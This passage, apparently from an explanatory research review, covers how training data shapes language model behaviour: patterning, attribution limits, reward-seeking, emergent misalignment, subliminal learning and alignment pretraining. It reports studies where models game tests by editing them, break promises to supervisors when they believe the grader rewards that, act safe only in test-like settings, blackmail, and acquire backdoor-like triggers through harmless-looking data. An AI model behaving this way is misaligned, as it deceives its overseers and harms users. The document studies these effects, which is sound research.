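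- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. An example is "))()". More of them should raise the LLC of counting and so favour nesting.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so the labels don't show which rule is right. The researchers generated about 19,000 strings of each kind and replaced ordinary incorrect strings in the training data with several copies of each. They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the same kind of held-out strings as before. On this test, a model that checks nesting scores 1 and a model that counts scores 0.

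| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction. With "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. Wang and Murfet suggest that the other change had a weaker effect because "almost equal" strings were already fairly common. They make up about 3.7% of randomly generated strings, compared with 0.5% for "almost nested" ones.

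Someone reading the training data would have had little reason to suspect these strings, because they are rare in random data and consistent with both rules.

### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

Wang and Murfet also used 15 of the original models to check whether the LLCs had changed as intended. With "almost nested" strings they had, since the LLC rose substantially in models that checked nesting and hardly changed in models that counted.

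With "almost equal" strings, the LLC of the counting models should have risen, but it fell. It fell much more in the nesting models, so the balance still moved towards nesting. The new strings had made nesting simpler instead of making counting more complex. The retrained models alone would have seemed to confirm the prediction fully.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have broken down. A susceptibility is a slope at the current data distribution, and a slope can mislead about large changes. Suppose, for instance, that the true response to a shift $h$ is

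$$h - 2h^2$$

The slope at zero is 1, so the linear prediction for a shift of 0.1 is a response of 0.1, close to the actual 0.08. For a shift of 0.7, the actual response is −0.28, opposite in sign to the linear prediction. In the altered dataset, roughly 70% of the incorrect strings were "almost equal" strings, so the shift in the data was very large.

The approximation may not be the only problem. The researchers described what the most extreme incorrect strings had in common and generated new strings to fit that description, rather than applying the computed weights directly. The new strings may lack some of what gave the original ones their effect. Adding only a few "almost equal" strings and checking whether the LLC of counting rises at first would help separate the two explanations.

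### A bias in a larger model

When *Patterning* appeared in January 2026, researchers had tried the method only on small transformers. In September, *Patterning in Practice* extended it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models score answers for reinforcement learning, and they often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted ones, partly because people chose the longer answer more often in the training data.

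The researchers used a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. As their target, they asked for a higher loss where style favours the correct answer and a lower loss where it favours the incorrect one. The formula turned this into a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and they trained the model again. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

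| | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The gap between the first and last columns shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model relied less on style but became no better at recognising correct answers. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked far worse, which suggests that the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond length.

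As a side effect, the new weights lowered accuracy from 96% to 52% on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. The researchers traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. The formula had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the loss of accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on style remained. Retraining thus confirmed the attribution, in a much larger model than those in the earlier experiments.

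The weights also worked for other Gemma 2 models without new measurements. In cases where style favours the incorrect answer, accuracy rose by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter model. It rose by only 2.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights therefore seem to reflect something about the data that depends on the model family.

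These changes were again too large for the linear theory to guarantee anything. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and the researchers handled those pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They say the theory supplies only a direction, and that the direction's usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They chose the target and strength by trying several options, and used the same benchmark to set the target and measure success.

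*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in four language models, giving influential fine-tuning examples more or less weight did not reliably change refusal rates as influence scores predicted. Changing the content of the examples could shift those rates when reweighting did not.

### What nobody has shown yet

The reward model is much larger than the first test models, and its style bias is a behaviour rather than a circuit. But the target consisted of benchmark losses, so the experiment doesn't show which internal structure changed. Researchers have not yet used patterning to produce a chosen circuit in a large language model. Dispositions such as flattery are also more difficult to turn into a target than style, because they are harder to separate from real quality. Wang and Murfet suggest targets such as "no component should respond to deception patterns", but have not tested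 any such target.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the data before training and did not adjust it during the run. They measured susceptibilities in a finished model and applied the resulting data weights from the first step of a new run, when the structures did not yet exist. Truong's objection that estimates made around fixed model weights may not describe what happens as training continues is especially relevant here.

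Wang and Murfet plan to measure repeatedly during training and adjust the data as structures form, but the measurements take a lot of compute. In the induction experiment, measuring took about 500 times as much compute as training the small model once, and for the reward model it took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Wang and Murfet expect measuring to take less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute rises roughly with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components at one checkpoint rises only in proportion to model size.

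## Why are complex behaviours hard to trace?

Complex behaviours such as flattery are harder to trace than induction heads. An induction head does one job, researchers have a standard test for it, and it forms in models small enough to retrain many times. None of this is true of complex behaviours. More compute would overcome some of the resulting difficulties, but no amount of compute would overcome the others, because there isn't always a single answer to which data caused a behaviour.

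### More causes than necessary

Suppose that 1,000 training documents encourage a behaviour, and that any 100 of them are enough to produce it. Removing one document changes nothing, but removing all 1,000 eliminates the behaviour. A method that measures the effect of removing each document on its own will therefore give all 1,000 a score of zero, even though together they cause the behaviour. Those scores would be correct, so measuring each document's effect more accurately wouldn't help.

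If a behaviour appears whenever the training data includes at least 100 of 1,000 relevant documents, one document makes a difference only when exactly 99 of the others are present. Training on random subsets of the data, as researchers do for the linear datamodelling score, can reveal that document's influence only if the subsets are small enough. If each document has a 50% chance of staying in, about 500 remain, and the behaviour almost always appears. If each has a 10% chance, exactly 99 of the others remain in about 4% of subsets, which is often enough to detect the influence. But to choose 10%, researchers would already need to know roughly what share of the documents is enough to produce the behaviour. Real behaviours probably weaken gradually instead of vanishing at a threshold, in which case the influence of one document would be tiny rather than zero.

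Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured something similar in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Leaving out each of 100,000 training images in turn would normally mean training 100,000 models. They avoided this by building each generator from components trained separately on different parts of the data and averaging the components' predictions.

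With four components, for example, a different pair could be trained on each image, which allows six images. Switching off the two components trained on an image removes its influence. Every other image still has at least one component left, because no two images share the same pair. The number of possible images rises quickly with the number of components, reaching 184,756 with twenty components and ten for each image.

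Dai and Gifford built 24 image generators from seven public image collections, using between 256 and 162,770 images for each. For each generated picture, they left out one unit of training data at a time, kept the random noise the same, and recorded the largest change that any removal caused. A unit was a single image for 16 of the generators, all the images of one person for six, and all the works of one artist for two. The largest change was smaller for generators trained on more images, a pattern they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, with a fairly close fit when they compared pixels ($R^2 = 0.85$) and a looser one when they compared content ($R^2 = 0.59$). In a separate test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures did not change by a single pixel, whichever training image they left out.

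Removing one image has less effect in a larger dataset, and the image's smaller share of the data does not by itself explain this. Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data whatever the dataset's size. The largest change still shrank between 256 and 8,192 images. They also trained 1,280 ordinary models from scratch, each without one image, and found a similar decline between 256 and 1,024 images. This second check matters because switching off a component also discards some of what the generator learned from other images, so the changes measured that way are probably too large. The small changes in the biggest generators are therefore convincing, but the exact rate of decline is less so.

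Similarity also became a worse guide to influence as the datasets grew. One picture from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but it hardly changed when Dai and Gifford left out all of Jones's work.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Zheng Dai argues that if removing any single piece of data leaves an output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. That is reasonable for single images, but the output can still have a cause in the data. In the example with 1,000 documents, this test would count every document as irrelevant, although together they are the whole cause. Dai and Gifford accept that attribution to larger groups may still work. They also note that even very large generators produce a near-copy of a training image roughly once in a million pictures.

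They suspect the decay occurs because important features are spread redundantly throughout the training set. If so, it should affect other kinds of model too, but MIT says whether it affects large language models is an open question.

When many documents teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them may have no effect, and more compute can't find an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers can look for the effect of a group of documents instead, but they need to know which documents belong together. Reading the documents may not help, because a trait can spread through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), for example, models acquired a trait involving owls from sequences of numbers.

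### Effects smaller than the noise

A document can also have a real effect that is too small to measure. Suppose that it raises the rate of a behaviour by one in a million, and that the rate varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average over $n$ runs has a standard error of $0.02/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks to the size of the effect when

$$n = \left(\frac{0.02}{10^{-6}}\right)^2 = 4 \times 10^8$$

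Even after 400 million retrainings, the effect would be no larger than the typical error. In the study that retrained small models on Wikipedia sentences to test grammar, each model took about 21 GPU-hours, so 400 million runs would take a single GPU almost a million years. A standard deviation of 0.02 may also be too low, because the parentheses models varied so much from run to run.

Removing many documents together makes their effect much easier to measure. If 10,000 documents each change the rate by one in a million, and the effects add up, removing them all changes the rate by 0.01. Sixteen runs would reduce the standard error to 0.005. Diffuse effects can therefore be measured with enough compute, provided that one knows which 10,000 documents to remove.

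Influence functions avoid the noise between training runs by estimating how one particular model would respond to a change in its training data. They can score a document whose effect is far too small to detect by retraining, but the usual tests use groups of documents, so they can't confirm the score of a single document.

### Contributions that don't add up

Suppose a behaviour forms only if the training data includes two sets of documents, A and B. Removing either set prevents the behaviour, so each seems to contribute 100%. If instead either set is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, so each seems to contribute 0%.

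One solution is the Shapley value, which averages each set's contribution over both possible orders of adding the sets. It gives each set 50% in both cases, so the scores add up to 100%, but they no longer distinguish sets that need each other from sets that can replace each other. Retraining on every combination would reveal the difference, but with 20 sets there are already 1,048,576 combinations. Even with unlimited compute, if A and B are both necessary, no experiment can determine what share of the behaviour "really" comes from A.

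Complex behaviours are hard to trace when they depend on more than one phase of training, which is probably common because commercial models go through several. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often bring out something the model learned in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems. Such a strategy depends on both the text the model learned it from and the rewards that led the model to use it.

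Reinforcement learning can also amplify a habit that the reward ignores. Suppose that a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. The simplest learning rule, plain policy gradient, changes the model's preference for each option in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model chooses option $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. At the start, $\bar{r}$ is 0.3, so the push towards A is $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ and the push towards B is only 0.07. By the time failures have dropped to just under 5%, the model uses A in about 84% of attempts and B in about 12%. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 1 to about 7 to 1, although the reward treats them identically.

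Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The rewards only enlarged a preference for A that pretraining had created, and without them the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1. Someone who compared the model before and after reinforcement learning would naturally attribute the preference to the rewards and overlook pretraining's role.

### Choosing what to measure

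An influence function needs a quantity that it can differentiate. For a factual answer, the log-probability of the answer works well. For flattery, the probability of one flattering sentence is not enough, because a model could become less likely to write that sentence while flattering people more often in other words. A better quantity is the average score of the answers that the model writes itself:

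$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[s(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to it, and $s$ measures how flattering the answer is. This average does have a gradient:

$$\nabla R = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Measuring a complex behaviour such as flattery takes many sampled answers. More compute can provide those, but it won't help researchers choose the prompts or define $s$, the score for the behaviour. For example, they have to decide whether warm praise for a fairly good poem counts as flattery. Two reasonable definitions could trace the behaviour to different training documents, and both results could be correct.

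A behaviour also may not show up in ordinary performance scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases, the model's score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

### The same conduct for different reasons

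Even an accurate measure of what models do can group together models that do it for different reasons. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by tailoring its code to the tests, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. Meinke calls this reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. Another model might solve the task honestly, without thinking about reward, and write identical code. The two dispositions may come from different parts of training.

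Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell such models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. For each test, they made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

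Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. If the model had believed in every test that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked more honest than the early one.

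The late checkpoint also sided with the grader more on trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the grader's average influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

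The trend comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the procedure many times before they got reliable results. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the procedure doesn't suit it.

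They also tested two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a loophole that let them pass by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This is better evidence about the cause because it compares models with and without a particular kind of training, but it still doesn't identify which tasks were responsible.

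If two dispositions produce the same answers on every test of ordinary behaviour, those answers can't show which one the model has. Researchers can instead measure what the model would do under different beliefs, but that takes a lot of fine-tuning. The coding-style tests used 36 fine-tuned models for each o3 checkpoint.

### When a model writes its own training data

In pretraining, researchers can remove a document without changing the others. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. Removing an early prompt changes the model's weights, and therefore the answers it writes and learns from for the rest of the run.

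"Everything else the same" can then mean two things. Researchers could remove the prompt and replay the original answers, which would measure the prompt's direct effect. Or they could remove it and let the model write new answers, which would also include all the later consequences. A prompt might have almost no direct effect and still change how the rest of the run goes. Researchers have to decide which effect they mean before they can measure it.

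Chance also affects training through the answers that the model happens to write. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong asked for this number in one way in half of the runs and in another way in the rest. All 60 models ended up somewhat different, even those trained with identical prompts, so the prompts can't explain all of the differences. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, and one gave itself credit for a "complete and well-structured draft". Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and an independent grader would presumably keep the runs more alike.

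Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. One such pressure may come from the variety of the training tasks rather than from any one of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate.

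A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose that each environment has its own trick that earns full reward, and that a general strategy works equally well everywhere. At the start, the model is 1,000 times as likely to use the trick. Each training step multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01, but a step in one environment strengthens only that environment's trick, whereas every step strengthens the general strategy. With 1,000 steps in total, the result depends on the number of environments:

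| Environments | Growth of each trick | Growth of the general strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,959 times | 20,959 times | Trick 1,000 times as likely |
| 2 | 145 times | 20,959 times | Trick 7 times as likely |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 20,959 times | General strategy 8 times as likely |

If researchers removed one of the ten environments and divided its steps among the other nine, the general strategy would still be about 7 times as likely as any trick. Removing the environments one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered much, even though the model had to train on several of them to learn to prefer the general strategy.

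The o3 results fit this idea but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, not runs with more and less varied tasks. Variety also can't be the whole explanation, because doing what the user wants is a general strategy too, and it gets just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. If the two strategies get the same reward throughout training, the rewards can't explain why a model learned one and not the other. The cause would have to be what the model already tended to do before reinforcement learning, or chance.

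## What do experiments with a known cause show?

If researchers write the training data themselves and compare models that differ only in that data, they know what caused any difference in behaviour. In several such experiments, the data looked nothing like the behaviour it produced.

### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf,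 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a fixed set of 48.

Secure code, used as a control, did not have this effect. In a second control, the user asked for insecure code for a security course, and the effect mostly disappeared. The flawed code was nearly identical with and without that stated reason, so the effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, from health to car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these domains made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

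A version of GPT-4o without any safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training. The model doesn't have to copy a malicious writer either, since the reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. In fine-tuning sets of 6,000 examples, making 25% of the health advice wrong was enough to cause some misalignment, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be wrong.

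To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked out the features that became more active after fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations. The one they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the tests found no misaligned answers.

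They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so the model probably had this concept before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice. But several other features, many related to sarcasm, also affected misalignment, and different datasets activated different ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

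The effect can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but attributes the recovery largely to a difference in answer length. The datasets are still useful because researchers know which examples are bad, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test attribution methods.

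### Harmless facts and hidden triggers

A model can learn bad behaviour from training examples that are each harmless. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes fine-tuning a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. Each fact fits many people, so a filter that checks one example at a time would pass all 90, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. After fine-tuning, the model said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data.

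In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on a mix of normal recipes and seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Someone who tested it without mentioning the sea would probably have concluded that the bad recipes had no effect outside cooking.

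### Numbers that carry a preference

The connection between data and behaviour can be even harder to see. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any visible reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Traits also passed to the student through code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights.

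A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start at $\theta_0$ and the teacher has since moved to $\theta_0 + \delta$. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

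$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher can't move the student in the opposite direction, whatever the input. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different $J$ and this guarantee doesn't hold.

The owl-loving teacher had a prompt, not altered weights, but Blank and colleagues found that the prompt worked much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. They estimated it as the average difference between activations $h$ with the trait prompt and with a neutral one:

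$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

Fine-tuning gave the student a vector similar to the teacher's. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

This also helps predict which traits will pass to students. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to Qwen2.5-7B did not make it prefer the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to students. The student seems to learn the vector regardless, but a preference appears only if the vector already has that meaning in the model. Different models represent concepts differently. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same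 trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on number sequences raised mentions of wolves from 8.9% of answers to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Even at rank 32, mentions fell to 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt used in training.

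"Artifact" may be too strong, since Cloud and colleagues also got reliable results with GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that any trait can pass through any data.

### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. This is known as distillation. They can try to keep the teacher's unwanted behaviours out of the new model by deleting answers that show them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates why this filtering works poorly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers.

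The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 project. The model often doubted that the year was 2026 when the training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but hardly ever when they were Olmo's original answers. The researchers then mixed the two sets, focusing on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce the confusion, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed it. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

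Deleting the role-play answers leaves the model without examples of how to handle such prompts, so it probably generalises from the teacher's remaining answers. Replacing them provides examples of what to do instead. This complicates the definition of an origin, which compares the original data with the same data minus some property. The role-play answers are a cause of blackmail if "minus" means replacing them, but seem irrelevant to it if "minus" means deleting them.

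Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) repeats part of this with publicly available models and 20,000 prompts. In one experiment, a Gemma 4 model that blackmailed in essentially every trial taught Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. In another, a Qwen3.5 model that often denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen taught a small Llama model:

| | Blackmail | Denial of facts about China |
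|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Related examples deleted | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Another model's answers supplied | 8.7% | about 5% |

The second filter had almost nothing to delete, because only four of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. So Conmy had to add 660 new prompts about China to supply honest answers. When the Qwen teacher answered the same 660 prompts, the denial rate rose to 48%.

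Conmy also transferred negative emotion, such as despair when a user keeps insisting that an answer is wrong, from Gemma 3 as the teacher to a Qwen base model as the student. A stricter filter that dropped twice as many examples lowered the student's average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. Both scores are mild, but higher than that of a student that learned from Llama. Google DeepMind found that the choice of teacher had little effect on this trait in Gemini, so it may depend more on the prompts or the student.

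Ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because the teachers and students came from different model families. Conmy also ruled out that the Qwen student produced despairing answers because it identified itself as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google changed which model the student identified itself as, but not how negative it became. We still don't know which features of the remaining answers transmit these traits. The same is true of the Phantom Transfer datasets, which reportedly also work across model families.

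### Stories about AI in pretraining

The experiments so far changed a model that had already finished pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text itself. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

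The test described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as making its successor loyal to its own values. Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents around one set of questions, based on articles about AI safety, and kept a second set, based on textbooks, entirely separate. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
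|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each article question had thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations, so the first column partly measures whether the model learned the expected answer. The second column is better evidence, and it shows a large effect from stories of well-behaved AI and none from stories of misaligned AI.

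Many of the stories about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. These stories worked better than removing the subject, even though they contain plenty of material that a cautious filter would delete. As in the security-course control, how the text presented bad behaviour seems to have mattered more than whether bad behaviour was mentioned.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with stories of well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model pretrained with extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one. Including those stories in pretraining may have made the misaligned behaviour easier to train away.

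Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding 500 million synthetic tokens in only the last 1% of training gave a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were spread over the whole run. Each condition had only one training run, and a choice between two options is a poor guide to what a capable agent would do. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that pretraining text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

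### A persona or a shared direction?

Why would bad code make a model praise dictators? Evans's leading explanation is that the model changes its idea of the character it is playing. Pretraining text contains many people who are malicious in general, and very few who are malicious in Python but kind in everything else. If $b$ is a broadly malicious character and $h$ a helpful one, the odds between them after $n$ training examples are

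$$\frac{P(b \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(b)}{P(h)}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{P(x_i \mid b)}{P(x_i \mid h)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ starts out 1,000 times less likely than $h$ but is nine times as likely to hide a flaw in its code. After four examples of such code, $b$ is about 6.6 times as likely as $h$. A character who is malicious only in code gains just as much from each example, so if it started 1,000 times less likely than $b$, it is still 1,000 times less likely. In the security-course version, a helpful character would write the same code, so each ratio is 1 and the examples don't change the odds.

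The seafood result also fits. Suppose a broadly malicious cook would leave only one meat recipe in ten unspoiled. Even if such a cook initially seemed a thousand times more likely than one who poisons only fish, three normal meat recipes would make the two equally likely. Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian inference, but the calculation shows how the same bad examples could have broad or narrow effects depending on what accompanies them.

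The rival explanation, which doesn't involve a character, is that training moves the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour too. This fits subliminal learning better, since Blank and colleagues found that student models learn even random vectors, which don't stand for any character. It can't easily explain the Hitler experiment, where the data contained no bad behaviour to strengthen, or traits that pass between model families. The experiments may not all have the same explanation.

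Nadaf tested both accounts of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then compared the activations to find directions that represent a persona. The directions were similar across four subjects, including code and medicine. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

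This is weaker support for a persona that existed before fine-tuning than it appears, because the model with the directions removed also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on. The intervention may simply have kept it from learning the task. Nadaf's version of the security-course control supports the persona account even less. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what the persona account predicts.

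Another of Nadaf's tests kept the amount of bad data fixed but spread it over four subjects instead of one. If the model is inferring a character, varied evidence should have a stronger effect. Spreading the data raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the separate effects could explain. But the result reversed on a measure that also counted changes in the aligned answers, and the rate of misaligned answers did not rise reliably when answers were sampled.

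Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. The correlation between misbehaviour and a prompt's distance from the training data averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, they chose the best layer for each combination and averaged over groups of prompts, which makes the correlation look stronger. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

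They also tried to suppress misalignment in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. This counts against the idea that every misaligned model shares a single direction, whether or not that direction is called a persona. It counts less against Evans's account, which allows a character to depend on context, as it did in the seafood model.

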